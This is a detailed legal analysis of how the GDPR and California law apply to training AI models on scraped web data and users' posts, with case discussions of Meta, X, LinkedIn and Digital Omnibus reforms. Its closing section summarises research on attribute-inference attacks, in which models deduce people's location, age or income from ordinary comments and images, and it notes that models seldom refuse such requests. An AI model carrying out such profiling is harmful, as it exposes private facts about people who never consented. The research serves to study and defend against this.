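#### Login walls and excluded sources

Data behind a login is not freely accessible, and the EDPB lists excluding it among the measures that can improve the balance. It treats some open data the same way if people could not be aware of how accessible it is. For example, a social network might send a scraper more than it shows ordinary visitors, such as exact times or access statistics. Similarly, few people listed in an online directory where anyone can look up one address at a time would expect a machine to copy the whole list.

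Other measures that can shift the balance include the following:

- leaving out publications that could expose someone to abuse, prejudice or physical harm
- limiting the crawl to certain periods
- publishing an up-to-date list of scraped sites
- keeping an opt-out list that people can join before the crawl begins
- deleting duplicates, which makes a model less likely to memorise a passage

Only measures beyond what the law already requires count as mitigation. The draft lists the exclusion of certain sources both as a way to comply with data minimisation and as a way to reduce the impact on people, so a developer that has excluded social networks for minors can't be sure whether this counts as mitigation or was already required. It is safer to treat exclusions as compulsory and to rely on other measures for mitigation, such as an early opt-out or tests for memorisation.

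In one EDPB example, a company that collects many public voice recordings to sell a voice generator, and does nothing to protect them or limit misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interest. In another, the developer of a text model generally can, if it scrapes only open sources whose content the data subjects have plainly made public themselves and respects copyright holders' opt-outs. It must also guard against memorisation, restrict harmful output, help people exercise their rights, and name its sources in a public policy. Few web-scale datasets would meet these conditions because, as the CommonPool audit showed, a copied picture or page usually gives no sign of who published it.

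### Informing people under Article 14

Under Article 14, a controller that gets personal data from somewhere other than the person must tell that person, normally within a month, who the controller is, why and on what legal basis it uses the data, what categories of data it holds, where it got them, and what rights the person has. Telling everyone whose data a crawl collects about it looks impossible, and Article 14(5)(b) makes an exception where informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

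The exception for disproportionate effort is meant mainly for archives, research and statistics, and the EDPB does not want other controllers to use it routinely. For the dataset as a whole, the developer must weigh the effort of informing people against the effect on them of not knowing. Relevant factors include the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards in place.

The draft gives two contrasting examples. In the first, a developer collects a very large volume of social media and forum posts going back twenty years and leaves out pages that directly identify people. Writing to everyone would take disproportionate effort. In the second, a developer fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further) on the past two years of discussions in a closed group of 5,000 people, which include full names and email addresses. It can write to each of them and should do so.

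Oddly, a company that scrapes data on millions of people can therefore escape a duty that binds a company that scrapes data on 5,000. The EDPB partly makes up for this by requiring developers that rely on the exception to publish the information, including the categories of data, the purposes and legal basis, the sources as precisely as possible, and the characteristics of the crawler. If a full list of sources would take disproportionate effort, the developer should list what it can, describe the kinds of source it left out and explain why. The EDPB also recommends a searchable list of web addresses with dates of collection. Developers that reuse a dataset should link to whoever scraped it.

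A public list helps only people who think to look for it, and there are many developers to check. But it lets website owners, journalists and regulators test a developer's claims, which letters to individuals would not.

### A news archive and a patients' forum

Suppose a company wants to train a text model to answer questions in German and sell it by subscription. It is considering scraping the free online archive of a regional newspaper, whose robots.txt allows crawlers, and a forum where people with a chronic illness compare treatments. Anyone can read the forum, but its members write under nicknames and its robots.txt disallows AI crawlers. The table applies the criteria of the opinion and the draft guidelines to each source.

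| | Newspaper archive | Patients' forum |
|---|---|---|
| **Interest** | Lawful and specific | The same |
| **Necessity** | Strong for current affairs and edited German; weak for private people's names | Weak: textbooks, patient leaflets and synthetic dialogues cover much of the same ground |
| **Nature of the data** | Mostly reports on public life, with some court cases and family notices | Health, in detail, about people who wanted to stay anonymous |
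| **Expectations** | Politicians can expect reuse; a private person in an old court report cannot | Members expect other patients to read their posts; the site refuses crawlers |
| **Informing people** | A public notice is probably enough | Individual notices if members can be reached, otherwise a public notice |
| **Likely result** | Passes with exclusions and safeguards | Fails |

The newspaper archive is less straightforward because journalists wrote the articles. Most of the people in them made nothing public themselves, so the EDPB's rule of thumb does not help the developer. Article 10 of the GDPR also restricts the use of data about criminal convictions. The balance therefore differs from page to page. The developer can drop court reports, family notices and readers' letters, replace the names of private people with placeholders where feasible, remove duplicates, and let people opt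 out before training. The archive probably passes the balancing test with these measures, but without them a regulator could reasonably decide that an old report of a shoplifting case should not be used to train a commercial model.

For the forum, the developer's best argument is that textbooks don't show how patients describe their own symptoms. That may well be true, but a model for general questions has only a modest need for such descriptions. The posts contain health details, and one that also mentions a town, an age and a rare diagnosis could identify a member despite a nickname. Members who learn of the scraping may also stop asking questions. The forum's robots.txt file is another argument against the developer, but the balance would be against it even without the file. The developer would also need an exception under Article 9 for the health data.

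The subject matters more than the format. An open gardening forum that allows crawlers and tells its members that AI developers may use their posts would probably pass more easily than the newspaper, because the members wrote the posts themselves.

### How the Digital Omnibus would change the rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding an Article 88c to the GDPR on legitimate interest as a legal basis for AI. According to a paper by the Council of the EU, where member state governments negotiate EU laws, the aim was to clarify when a controller may rely on it to develop and use AI. The proposed safeguards included more transparency and an unconditional right to object. That right would have been an improvement for individuals, because under the present Article 21 they must give reasons that relate to their own situation, and the controller can refuse if it shows compelling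 grounds.

Latvia criticised Article 88c in comments to the Council of the EU (2026), arguing that rules for a single technology would harm the GDPR's coherence and its neutrality between technologies. The Brussels think tank CERRE found the drafting poor. Its *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) objects to the vague phrase "where appropriate", the undefined "operation" of AI, and the room left for member states to still require consent. The commentary site ZTFR takes the view in *The Digital Omnibus and AI* that the article "clarifies, but it does not transform".

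A Council compromise text of 15 April 2026 removed the article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Agence Europe also reported that the EU's data protection bodies had supported the article on condition that it contained safeguards, so the Council went further than they had asked. A new text of 21 May brought back language suggesting that AI could rely on legitimate interest, which the journalists Tar and Newman (2026) listed among its main additions.

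That language was probably not a new article. In June, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a post on the legal and economic blog Truth on the Market, said that the legitimate-interest provision had been removed and that the remaining reforms were mostly in recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law. In September, industry groups were still asking for the provision's return in a *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026). The operative article reappeared that month as Article 88bis in a leaked text from Ireland, which was chairing the Council. In *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), the European Trade Union Committee for Education (ETUCE) urged governments to reject it.

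The member states' ambassadors examined the Irish compromise on 7 October without adopting it, and agreed a revised version on 21 October. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, identifies the agreed text as document 14756/26, a 179-page mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament. The text is not law, unlike the separate part of the Omnibus that postponed deadlines in the AI Act, which has been in force since July 2026.

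Article 88bis would allow controllers to rely on legitimate interest to process personal data for developing and operating an AI system or model. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that the balancing test remains because the new article refers to Article 6(1)(f), which contains it. Safeguards and the existing right to object would apply to AI processing on any legal basis.

| | GDPR in December 2026 | Commission's Article 88c | Council's Article 88bis |
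|---|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate interest for AI** | Available case by case under the general rule | Named expressly | Named expressly |
| **Balancing test** | Yes | Yes | Yes, by reference to Article 6(1)(f) |
| **Right to object** | With reasons; the controller can refuse on compelling grounds | Unconditional | As in the GDPR now, but for all AI processing |
| **Safeguards** | General duties | A list specific to AI, including more transparency | General duties |

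noyb (2026), the Austrian privacy group led by Max Schrems, calls the Council's position a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It argues that AI companies' profits would generally override people's rights. The article would cover people who were never customers of an AI company, data they entered decades ago, and almost anything done "in the context of AI". noyb thinks the safeguards only repeat existing duties. Schrems made a similar complaint in September in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026).

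The charge is partly right, since the Council dropped the unconditional right to object and the duties it mentions do largely exist. But legitimate interest already covers old data and people who are not customers, as the EDPB's example of twenty-year-old forum posts shows. Cornelißen's summary does not support the claim that AI processing would become automatically lawful, because a developer would still have to show necessity and pass the balancing test. It is unclear how courts would treat an article that seemed to change nothing. Judges usually assume that lawmakers add a provision for a reason, so they might read this one as a hint that the balance normally favours the developer. Parliament could prevent that by stating in the article that it creates no presumption.

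Reports also differ on how Germany voted. noyb counts it among the supporters, but Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that it voted against the position, together with Austria and Estonia. Rudl is very probably right, since this account is more specific and fits Germany's reported objections. Germany wanted an impact assessment first and a shorter wait before websites may repeat a cookie request, and Rijo notes that trade secrets were among its red lines. These objections concern other parts of the package, so the vote is not evidence that Germany opposed Article 88bis, and noyb may have been referring to Germany's view of that article.

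The Parliament acts next, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. A joint draft report from its civil liberties and industry committees, published in June, largely kept an earlier draft's safeguards for people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). On 6 October the political camps were still far apart, Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. The Parliament must settle its position before it can negotiate a final text with the Council, and Rudl expects it to do so in February 2027. Until a new law takes effect, developers have to pass the current three-part test.

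## Training on users' own posts, chats and messages

A company that trains on its own users' data has some advantages over a scraper, since it can write to users before it starts and put a switch in their account settings. But because it can contact them directly, it can't use the exception that allows some scrapers to publish a general notice. Article 13 of the GDPR requires it to tell users about a new purpose before using their data for it. The main difficulty is that it collected the data for another purpose. Someone who posted holiday photographs on Facebook in 2009 had no reason to expect them to be used to train AI.

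### When a new purpose is compatible

Article 6(4) lists five factors for judging whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one. The table applies them to three kinds of data a technology company might hold.

| | Public post on a social network | Conversation with a chatbot | Private message to a friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Link between the purposes** | Weak: the user wanted to reach people, and the company wants to build a product | Closer: training may improve the chatbot that the user is talking to | Almost none: the company's task was to deliver the message |
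| **Context and relationship** | The user chose to publish, though perhaps long before generative AI existed | The user addressed the company's own product, often in confidence | Both people expected privacy, and one may have no dealings with the company |
| **Nature of the data** | Mixed | Often includes health, money and relationships | Often intimate |
| **Possible consequences** | The model may repeat something already public | The model may reveal something that only the user and the company knew | The model may reveal a secret of someone who never heard of the training |
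| **Safeguards** | Notice, opt-out, removal of names and addresses | The same, and short storage periods | An opt-out helps only one of the two people |
| **Likely result** | Defensible with strong safeguards | Uncertain; depends heavily on notice and filtering | Incompatible |

Lawyers disagree about whether compatibility is enough by itself. A recital of the GDPR suggests that a company with a compatible new purpose can keep relying on the legal basis under which it first collected the data. But the Higher Regional Court of Cologne held in a 2025 judgment, published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, that Article 6(4) is not a permission of its own, so a company also needs a legal basis for the training. This matters to users because the right to object applies only when a controller relies on legitimate interest or a public task. If a social network could train on posts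 under the contract by which it hosts them, its users would have no right to object.

### The right to object

People can object under Article 21 at any time but must give reasons, and the company can refuse only if it has compelling grounds or needs the data for a legal claim. It normally has a month to reply, and people can require it to suspend the use of their data in the meantime. The company must also tell people about this right clearly and separately from other information, so a sentence deep in a privacy policy is not enough.

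Many companies let users opt out through a switch or form without giving reasons, which is more than Article 21 of the GDPR requires. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 lists an unconditional opt-out among the measures that can help a developer pass the balancing test for legitimate interest.

### Meta's use of public posts

In March 2024 Meta informed the DPC that it planned to train its language model on public content from adults on Facebook and Instagram in Europe. It told users on 10 June that training would start on 26 June. After the DPC and Verbraucherzentrale NRW raised concerns and noyb filed complaints, Meta postponed the training that month. In September the DPC asked the EDPB for the guidance that became Opinion 28/2024.

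Meta revised its plan and announced on 14 April 2025 that it would begin training on 27 May. It would use adults' public posts, comments, profile pictures, photographs, videos and reviews, and their conversations with Meta's AI. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists the improvements Meta had made in response to regulators, including individual notices, a longer notice period, a simpler in-app objection form, filters on the training data and the model's output, and a written assessment of compatibility. Users could also keep their old posts out of the training data by making them private. The DPC did not prohibit the training, but required Meta to report by October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked.

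According to Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025), Hamburg's data protection authority opened urgent proceedings shortly before Meta was due to start training on Germans' data, and wanted to stop it from doing so for at least three months. Meta nevertheless began on 27 May.

Verbraucherzentrale NRW had applied to the Cologne court for an injunction on 12 May. It argued that Meta had not shown the training to be necessary and proportionate, that Meta's safeguards would have little practical effect, and that the plan broke the GDPR's ban on processing special category data. It also argued that combining Facebook and Instagram data violated the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that puts extra duties on the largest platforms. Meta replied that no less intrusive method would work as well and that it needed European users' data to teach its AI regional customs.

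The court refused the injunction on 23 May. It accepted AI training as a legitimate purpose and, as the law firm Loschelder (2025) reports, saw no equally effective but less intrusive way to get the large amounts of data needed. Mondaq's *AI models may be trained with publicly available data from social networks* lists what counted in Meta's favour in the balancing test. Meta used only adults' accounts and material they had published voluntarily, and it removed details such as addresses and licence plates. It had also announced the plan in 2024 and told users that they could object.

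The court held that a platform combines data under the Digital Markets Act only when it deliberately links information about the same person, as it would to build a profile. It found that Meta was not doing this, because it was putting fragments from both services into one unsorted training set. The judges acknowledged that some legal scholars disagree, and that the law's aim of stopping large platforms from profiting by pooling data supports their view. They could not consult the European Commission or the EU's Court of Justice because the proceedings were urgent.

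The judgment is useful to Meta but narrow. The court made only a summary examination, which took eleven days. The association had limited its application to public posts, so the court did not rule on conversations with Meta's AI, and a developer cannot rely on the judgment to justify training on chats. The court also gave weight to the notice and the right to object, so a company without them could expect a different result.

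A Dutch foundation applied to another German court on 27 June to stop the training, a month after it had begun. The Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025) rejected the application on 12 August because the matter was no longer urgent. The foundation had known of the plan since April, and the court held that an organisation can't wait for the training to start if it had more than a month's warning and could have applied earlier. The court did not decide whether the training was lawful. Campaign groups in Germany therefore need to go to court soon after such a plan is announced.

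### X and Grok

X, formerly Twitter, also relied on legitimate interest to use Europeans' posts for its chatbot Grok. Kelly and O'Shea explain that X switched the data sharing on by default and added an opt-out setting only after it had begun using the posts. Complainants also argued that X's privacy policy, dated September 2023, did not make clear that X would use their data to train models.

On 8 August 2024 the DPC applied to the Irish High Court under section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018, its first use of this emergency power to seek a halt to processing. X agreed to suspend its use of public posts collected from European users between 7 May and 1 August. According to Simmons & Simmons' *DPC 2024 Annual Report*, X later made this commitment permanent and agreed to delete the datasets, which ended the case. Because the parties settled, the court never decided whether X could have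 relied on legitimate interest.

The dispute resumed in April 2025, when the DPC opened a formal inquiry into X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok. Maples Group's *Spotlight on the Irish Data Protection Commission's Annual Report* mentions new inquiries into X that year. These inquiries are separate from the later complaints about pictures of real people that Grok generated.

Meta and X wanted similar data for similar reasons and claimed the same legal basis. Meta stopped when the regulator objected and gave its users six weeks' notice before it started again. X gave its users a choice only after it had begun processing their data.

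### What the DPC found in its supervision

Most companies deal with the Data Protection Commission (DPC) out of court. Its supervisors review plans for new products before launch, in a voluntary process separate from formal inquiries. In September 2026 the DPC published a report on about 180 AI products and services that it had reviewed this way between 2021 and 2025 (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The companies included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and DeepSeek, and most reviews ended with recommendations.

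The DPC said its main concerns were the use of legitimate interest as a legal basis for training and the quality of the information people receive. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, reports that 72% of the supervisors' decisions involved transparency. This figure doesn't count infringements, since the supervisors often comment on plans a company can still change. Some companies believed they had good reasons for secrecy. A bank's fraud detector, for example, works less well if criminals know how it operates.

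The DPC holds that a company must inform people before it processes their data, and that later disclosure does not make up for failing to do so. It also criticised notices that are hard to find, do not address users, or sit in features people never open. These failings also undermine the right to object, because people cannot object to training they don't know about.

The review describes the DPC's own work, and the DPC presents its recommendations as a success. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the companies' assessments are mostly confidential. Newman (2026), in *AI models must apply 'balancing test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis*, quotes a DPC commissioner as saying that the DPC can review whether developers apply the balancing test correctly.

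### Private messages and AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks for a user, such as answering email or booking travel, and many need access to the user's accounts. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026), several companies had planned to train models on data that their agents or similar tools extracted from private message services. The DPC called such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and said that it does not comply with the GDPR.

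The companies committed not to train on private communications. Several also promised not to use special category data, such as health records that an agent might read in a connected app, but talks on this were still continuing. The DPC did not name the companies, so users cannot tell whether their provider is among them.

The statement is a strong signal, but it is not a binding decision and gives little legal reasoning. It also leaves some borderline cases open. If a user pastes a friend's email into a chatbot to get help with a reply, the developer receives the same words without any connection to a mailbox. The DPC's concern about people who don't know what is happening applies equally to the friend. A cautious developer would therefore filter pasted correspondence out of its training data or leave out such conversations altogether.

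### People who never used the service

Users regularly post about people who have no account. A public Instagram photograph may show a colleague, and a Facebook comment may mention a neighbour's divorce. The Schleswig-Holstein court considered it obvious from Meta's announcement that training on adults' posts would also use data about children and other third parties. It added that Meta's measures had by no means effectively prevented this.

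The Dutch foundation complained that only registered users could object, and only to the use of what they had published themselves. The court did not rule on this, but a form open to everyone would not solve the problem. Non-users get no in-app notification and may never learn of the training. Those who do must help the company find the relevant posts, which is difficult if they have a common name. Under Article 12, a company can refuse a request if it shows that it cannot identify the person. Removing names from the training data protects people but also makes their data harder to find.

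The Cologne court's treatment of sensitive facts makes this worse. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, the judges assumed, without being entirely sure, that the ban on processing special category data applies to third parties only once they ask for removal. A woman whose cousin has written publicly about her illness would have to discover both the post and the training before the ban protected her. This is the least convincing part of the judgment, because it relies on the people who know least about the processing to request protection.

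The most reliable remedy is for the company to act without waiting for requests. It can leave out photographs with recognisable faces, remove the names of private people, and skip posts that are mainly about someone other than the poster. This shrinks the training set but protects everyone mentioned, including people who will never make a request.

### What makes an opt-out work

An opt-out works only if people learn about it in time and can easily use it, and very few people learn about one from an updated privacy policy alone. Meta notified users in its apps and by email and published a press release, and most users had at least four weeks to respond.

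The default setting largely determines how much data a company gets, since many people never change their settings. In late 2025 the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini used conversations for training unless the user turned this off. Under terms announced in August 2025, Anthropic asked Claude's consumer users to choose, with the switch preset to "on". OpenAI and Anthropic did not train on business customers' data by default. Companies revise these terms often, so anyone assessing them should save a dated copy of the settings page and the policy.

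The GDPR does not forbid a training setting that is on by default, but a preset choice is not valid consent. The company must therefore rely on another legal basis, usually legitimate interest, and do the full balancing test. That test would be easier to pass for public posts than for conversations about an illness.

An objection made before training keeps the data out of the model, whereas removing data from a finished model is much harder. A company should therefore open the opt-out well before it builds the dataset and check for new objections just before each training run. It should also apply objections to old posts, because Meta's plan covered everything that users had made public since they opened their accounts.

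After a review by the Data Protection Commission (DPC), LinkedIn combined an opt-out with other limits on its AI training, which it planned to start in early November 2025. It reduced the amount of personal data, excluded users under 18, added filters for sensitive information and let people opt out in their account settings, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI training* (2025). The DPC also required a report on the safeguards within five months of the start, according to its own *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training*. The age limit and the filters protect people who never open their settings, and the filters can also help people whom users write about.

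## Sensitive facts about people, stated or inferred

Filters for sensitive information, like the ones LinkedIn added, help a company comply with Article 9 of the GDPR. Article 9 applies on top of the ordinary rules, so a developer with a sound legitimate interest in using web pages or users' posts still may not process the special category data in them unless an exception in Article 9(2) also applies.

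### The prohibition and its exceptions

The ten exceptions cover explicit consent, employment and social security law, saving the life of someone who cannot consent, the internal work of bodies such as churches and trade unions, data that people have manifestly made public, legal claims, substantial public interest, health care, public health, and archiving, research and statistics. Several apply only if EU or national law provides for the processing. None corresponds to legitimate interest. A company that scrapes the web can't ask for explicit consent, for the same reasons that rule out ordinary consent, so in practice it depends on the exception for data "manifestly made public by the data subject".

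The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that exception in July 2023 in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21). Germany's competition authority had objected to Facebook collecting data about its users' visits to other websites and apps and linking it to their accounts. The court held that the exception covers only what people publish about themselves, and that the person must have intended, "explicitly and by a clear affirmative action", to make the information public. Visiting a website about an illness does not meet that test. On a site that lets people choose who sees an entry, pressing a "Like" button or filling in a form meets it only if the person understood the settings and chose an unlimited audience. On a site without such settings, the person must have explicitly agreed, after the site clearly informed them, to let anyone with access see the entry.

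A person who makes one sensitive fact public does not thereby allow companies to process related data. Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. In October 2024 the court ruled that this did not allow Meta to process other data about his orientation, some of it gathered outside the platform, to personalise advertising (summarised in *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2024).

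The table applies these tests to pages that a crawler might copy.

| Page | Does it reveal special category data? | Did the person manifestly make it public? |
|---|---|---|
| A councillor's post about her own faith, set to "public" | Yes | Yes |
| A news report about an actor's cancer | Yes | Not through the report; perhaps through an earlier statement |
| A guest's blog post naming the two grooms at a wedding | Yes, by deduction | No, because the guest published it |
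| A patient's forum post under an identifiable nickname | Yes | Only if the forum's settings or notices made the audience clear |

Even where the exception applies, a developer will often be unable to prove it from a crawled copy.

### Facts that follow from other facts

The wedding post falls under Article 9, even though it doesn't mention anyone's sexual orientation, because of the CJEU's earlier judgment in *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022). A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, including the name of each person's spouse, cohabitee or partner. The Vilnius court hearing the case pointed out that readers could work out someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name, and asked whether publishing the name therefore meant processing special category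 data.

The CJEU has held that Article 9 covers data that discloses a sensitive fact only through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction". The article prohibits processing data "revealing" ethnicity, politics, religion or union membership, but data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation, and "concerning" suggests a more direct link. The court rejected that distinction because the GDPR itself defines health data as data that "reveal" someone's state of health, and because Article 9 exists to give people extra protection where processing could seriously interfere with their private lives. That protection would lose much of its effect if it covered only what a document states openly.

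The next judgments applied this to commercial data. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the CJEU held that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, whether or not the company wants it, and whether it concerns a user of the service or anybody else. In the *Lindenapotheke* case, the law firm Baker McKenzie reports, the court followed both earlier judgments for online orders of non-prescription medicines that only pharmacies may sell. A customer's name, address and purchases were enough to make the order health data.

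None of these judgments sets a minimum strength for the inference. A partner's name is strong evidence, and a pharmacy order is weaker, since people also buy medicine for relatives. A surname, a fondness for gluten-free recipes or a photograph taken outside a mosque is weaker still. If every such clue counted, most information about people would be special category data, and the ordinary rules in Article 6 would rarely apply on their own. Courts will probably not go that far, but developers can't yet know which clues will count.

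### Why a strict reading would prohibit most web crawls

In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* the CJEU also held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data as a block and cannot separate the items at that point, Article 9 prohibits processing the whole set if it contains "at least one sensitive data item" to which no exception applies.

Nearly every large crawl fits that description. The CommonPool audit found names linked to a religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation even in its small sample, and the Japanese search confirmed medical or criminal histories in about one text in 2,100. At the Japanese rate, a crawl of a billion similar pages would contain nearly half a million such texts. Under *OT* the count is higher, because it also includes pages from which such facts can be deduced. The exception for information that people publish about themselves doesn't cover the many pages written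 by someone else, and a single such page would make the whole crawl unlawful.

Developers can argue that the passage on mixed data is a preliminary remark, absent from the formal rulings at the end of the judgment, which the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights reproduces in *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*. National courts read the rulings in the light of the reasoning, however, so this argument only reduces the problem. Developers can also argue that they can separate the data by filtering, but a scraper often can't identify sensitive data until it has copied the page, which is the situation the court described. Facebook linked the data to individual accounts, an important difference from developers, who put scraped pages into one large unsorted set. Yet the court's test was whether the data allow a sensitive fact to be revealed, and a page about a named person's illness does so in any collection.

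### The exception for incidental and residual data

The EDPB relies on an older case about search engines to limit how the Article 9 prohibition applies. In *GC and Others* (C-136/17, September 2019), four people wanted Google to stop listing certain pages, some about their politics, religion or criminal records, in the results for their names. A search engine constantly indexes sensitive pages and cannot ask everyone for consent. The court did not exempt it from Article 9, but held that the prohibition binds the operator "within the framework of his responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the operator must check a result when the person concerned asks.

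According to the EDPB, this reasoning can also help a developer that scrapes the web for training data, but only after a case-by-case analysis. Four conditions apply:

- The processing resembles a search engine's in relevant respects.
- The developer processes special category data only incidentally and residually. It does not intend to collect any, and some gets through despite its precautions.
- It is difficult or impossible to assess whether the material contains such data, and therefore to keep it out.
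- The developer takes measures, within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities, to stop such data from spreading.

To meet the last condition, the developer must first take the precautions that data minimisation already requires before the crawl, such as setting precise collection criteria and excluding certain sites. After the crawl, it must immediately delete any sensitive data it identifies, as well as data that a person's request plausibly indicates is covered by Article 9. During development, it must test the model's resistance to extraction and filter the model's output. Once the system is in use, the developer must monitor its output and respond when sensitive data appears, for instance by strengthening the filters or restricting certain prompts. It must also check regularly that these measures work and keep up with better techniques.

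A search engine under *GC and Others* has much less to do, since it mostly responds to requests. The EDPB has good reason to ask more of developers, because a search engine can quickly remove a link and leave the original page alone, while a developer can't easily remove a fact from a trained model. This difference between search engines and developers also makes the first condition the most doubtful of the four. Both search engines and crawlers for training data copy huge numbers of public pages without choosing them for their sensitive content. But the court tied a search engine's responsibility to the list of results that appears when someone searches for a person's name, and training has no equivalent step. A court could therefore accept the comparison for the crawl but reject it for the later steps.

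The third condition could reward developers for not auditing their data, since they could then truthfully say they don't know what it contains. The EDPB tries to prevent this by requiring developers to prove that they meet the conditions and that their measures work, which takes an audit.

In the Omnibus negotiations, lawmakers are considering a firmer basis for the same idea. According to a Council of the EU paper, the Commission proposed a new exception for developing and operating AI. Subject to safeguards, it would apply when some special category data remains even though the controller does not aim to process it. The Council kept the exception in its position of October 2026. Cornelißen explains that the data may be in the training set only incidentally and as a residue. A company that finds any must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and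 away from third parties.

The Commission had proposed to allow the fallback whenever deletion would take disproportionate effort, and technical impossibility is a much stricter test. A developer can always delete an item from the dataset and retrain the model, at enormous cost, so on a literal reading developers would seldom qualify. The duty to keep data from third parties also creates a problem for companies that publish their models' weights. Once outsiders can download a model, its developer can't make them run an output filter, so any sensitive data they can extract from it has already reached third parties.

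In its comments to the Council of the EU, Latvia objects to both Article 88c and this exception on the ground that the GDPR should not single out one technology. The objection has some merit, since search engines and web archives also hold residual sensitive data and would still have to rely on *GC and Others*. Lawmakers could meet the objection by extending the exception to every controller in that position.

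### Whether looking for sensitive data breaks the rule

A developer has to find sensitive data before deleting it. The GDPR counts consulting and erasing data as processing, and the CJEU regards the purpose of processing as irrelevant under Article 9. A program that searches a crawl for mentions of illness in order to remove them is therefore processing health data. It may also create health data, for example by labeling a named blogger's page "mentions depression". Such programs are often wrong, but an incorrect label still counts as health data.

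The objection is formally correct, but it leads to absurd results. Article 17 requires controllers to erase data they have processed unlawfully, and they can't erase data without looking for it. The EDPB's draft also makes filtering a condition of compliance, so it can hardly treat filtering as a violation. The real, narrower difficulty is that the EDPB's second condition excludes intentional processing, and a search for health data is intentional. The draft doesn't resolve this, but one sentence in the final version could. EU legislators faced a similar problem with using special category data to detect bias in AI systems, and they wrote an express permission into the AI Act. This suggests that they didn't consider a good purpose sufficient by itself.

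Until the EDPB or a court clarifies the point, a developer can reduce the risk by excluding whole sites by address before the crawl, which involves no judgement about any individual. It can also run the filter immediately after copying, delete the matches and keep only total counts. A log of the deleted pages with the reason for each deletion would be a directory of people with illnesses, far more dangerous than the scattered originals. Reusing the matches to train a better detector would be a new and deliberate use that needs a separate exception.

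### Sensitive information and inferences in California

The CCPA protects sensitive facts mainly by letting residents restrict what a business does with them. Its category of "sensitive personal information" overlaps with Article 9 of the GDPR on health, religion, ethnicity, union membership, genetic data and sexual orientation. It also includes Social Security numbers, precise location, immigration status, account details with passwords, and the contents of messages that were not addressed to the business. It doesn't include political opinions. A business may collect all this without consent, but residents can tell it to use the information only for the service they asked for and a few other purposes, such as security.

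California's right to limit the use of sensitive personal information does not apply if a business collects or processes the information without the purpose of inferring characteristics about a person. A developer that trains a general model on forum posts can argue that its purpose is to teach the model language, not to learn about any poster's health. The CJEU rejected this kind of argument under Article 9 of the GDPR. California also exempts publicly available information, which covers much of a web crawl.

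Inferences have stronger protection. In March 2022 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, concluded in Opinion No. 20-303 that residents can demand to see what a business has inferred about them, on two conditions. The inference must come from a kind of information that the CCPA lists, and the business must use it to create a profile of the person, reflecting things like preferences, behaviour or abilities. This applies whether the business made the inference itself or bought it, and even if the source is public. For example, a business that infers from property records that a couple has probably just had a child must disclose that inference on request, although the records themselves are outside the Act. The business need not reveal its method if that is a trade secret, but it must justify any refusal.

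An attorney general's opinion doesn't bind courts, though they usually give it weight. If they follow this one, a Californian may have a right to see the profile that a developer's system built from her public posts, but no right to know that the developer copied them.

### What models can infer from ordinary text

Staab, Vero and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested in *Beyond Memorization* (2023) whether language models could infer private facts from people's scattered remarks, a task that until recently took a human reader. They collected public comments from 520 Reddit users. Human annotators recorded what they could infer from the comments about each user's age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. The researchers then gave the comments to nine models and asked for the same facts.

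GPT-4, the best model, gave the right answer on its first guess about 85% of the time and within its first three guesses about 95% of the time. The researchers estimated that it cost about a hundredth as much as people doing the same task and took a 240th of the time. In one of their examples, a commuter complains of always waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". The comment doesn't include a place name, but Melbourne is known for hook turns, and the model infers that the writer lives there.

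These percentages measure agreement with the annotators, who couldn't independently verify the facts. They also cover only facts that a human could find in the text, so a model couldn't necessarily work out 85% of the personal facts about any stranger. Still, the models inferred these facts quickly and cheaply enough for someone to profile a whole forum.

Later researchers have mostly kept this design. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes the attack formally. The attacker puts a person's texts between an opening instruction and a closing instruction that names the attributes to infer, and the model returns one guess for each. The score counts the guesses that match the true values, averaged over everyone in the dataset. If the attacker asks for age, city and sex and the model gets only the last two right, the score for that person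 is two out of three. The score needs to be compared with simple guessing, because on a forum where 80% of the members are men, answering "male" every time would be right 80% of the time without revealing anything about any individual.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes how this research spread from text to other material. Tömekçe and colleagues tested models on images and found that generally more capable models are better at inferring private attributes. Luo and colleagues found that models that reason about images are good at working out where a photo was taken and seldom refuse to do so. Green and colleagues concluded that the reasoning some models write before answering can disclose more private information than the answer does.

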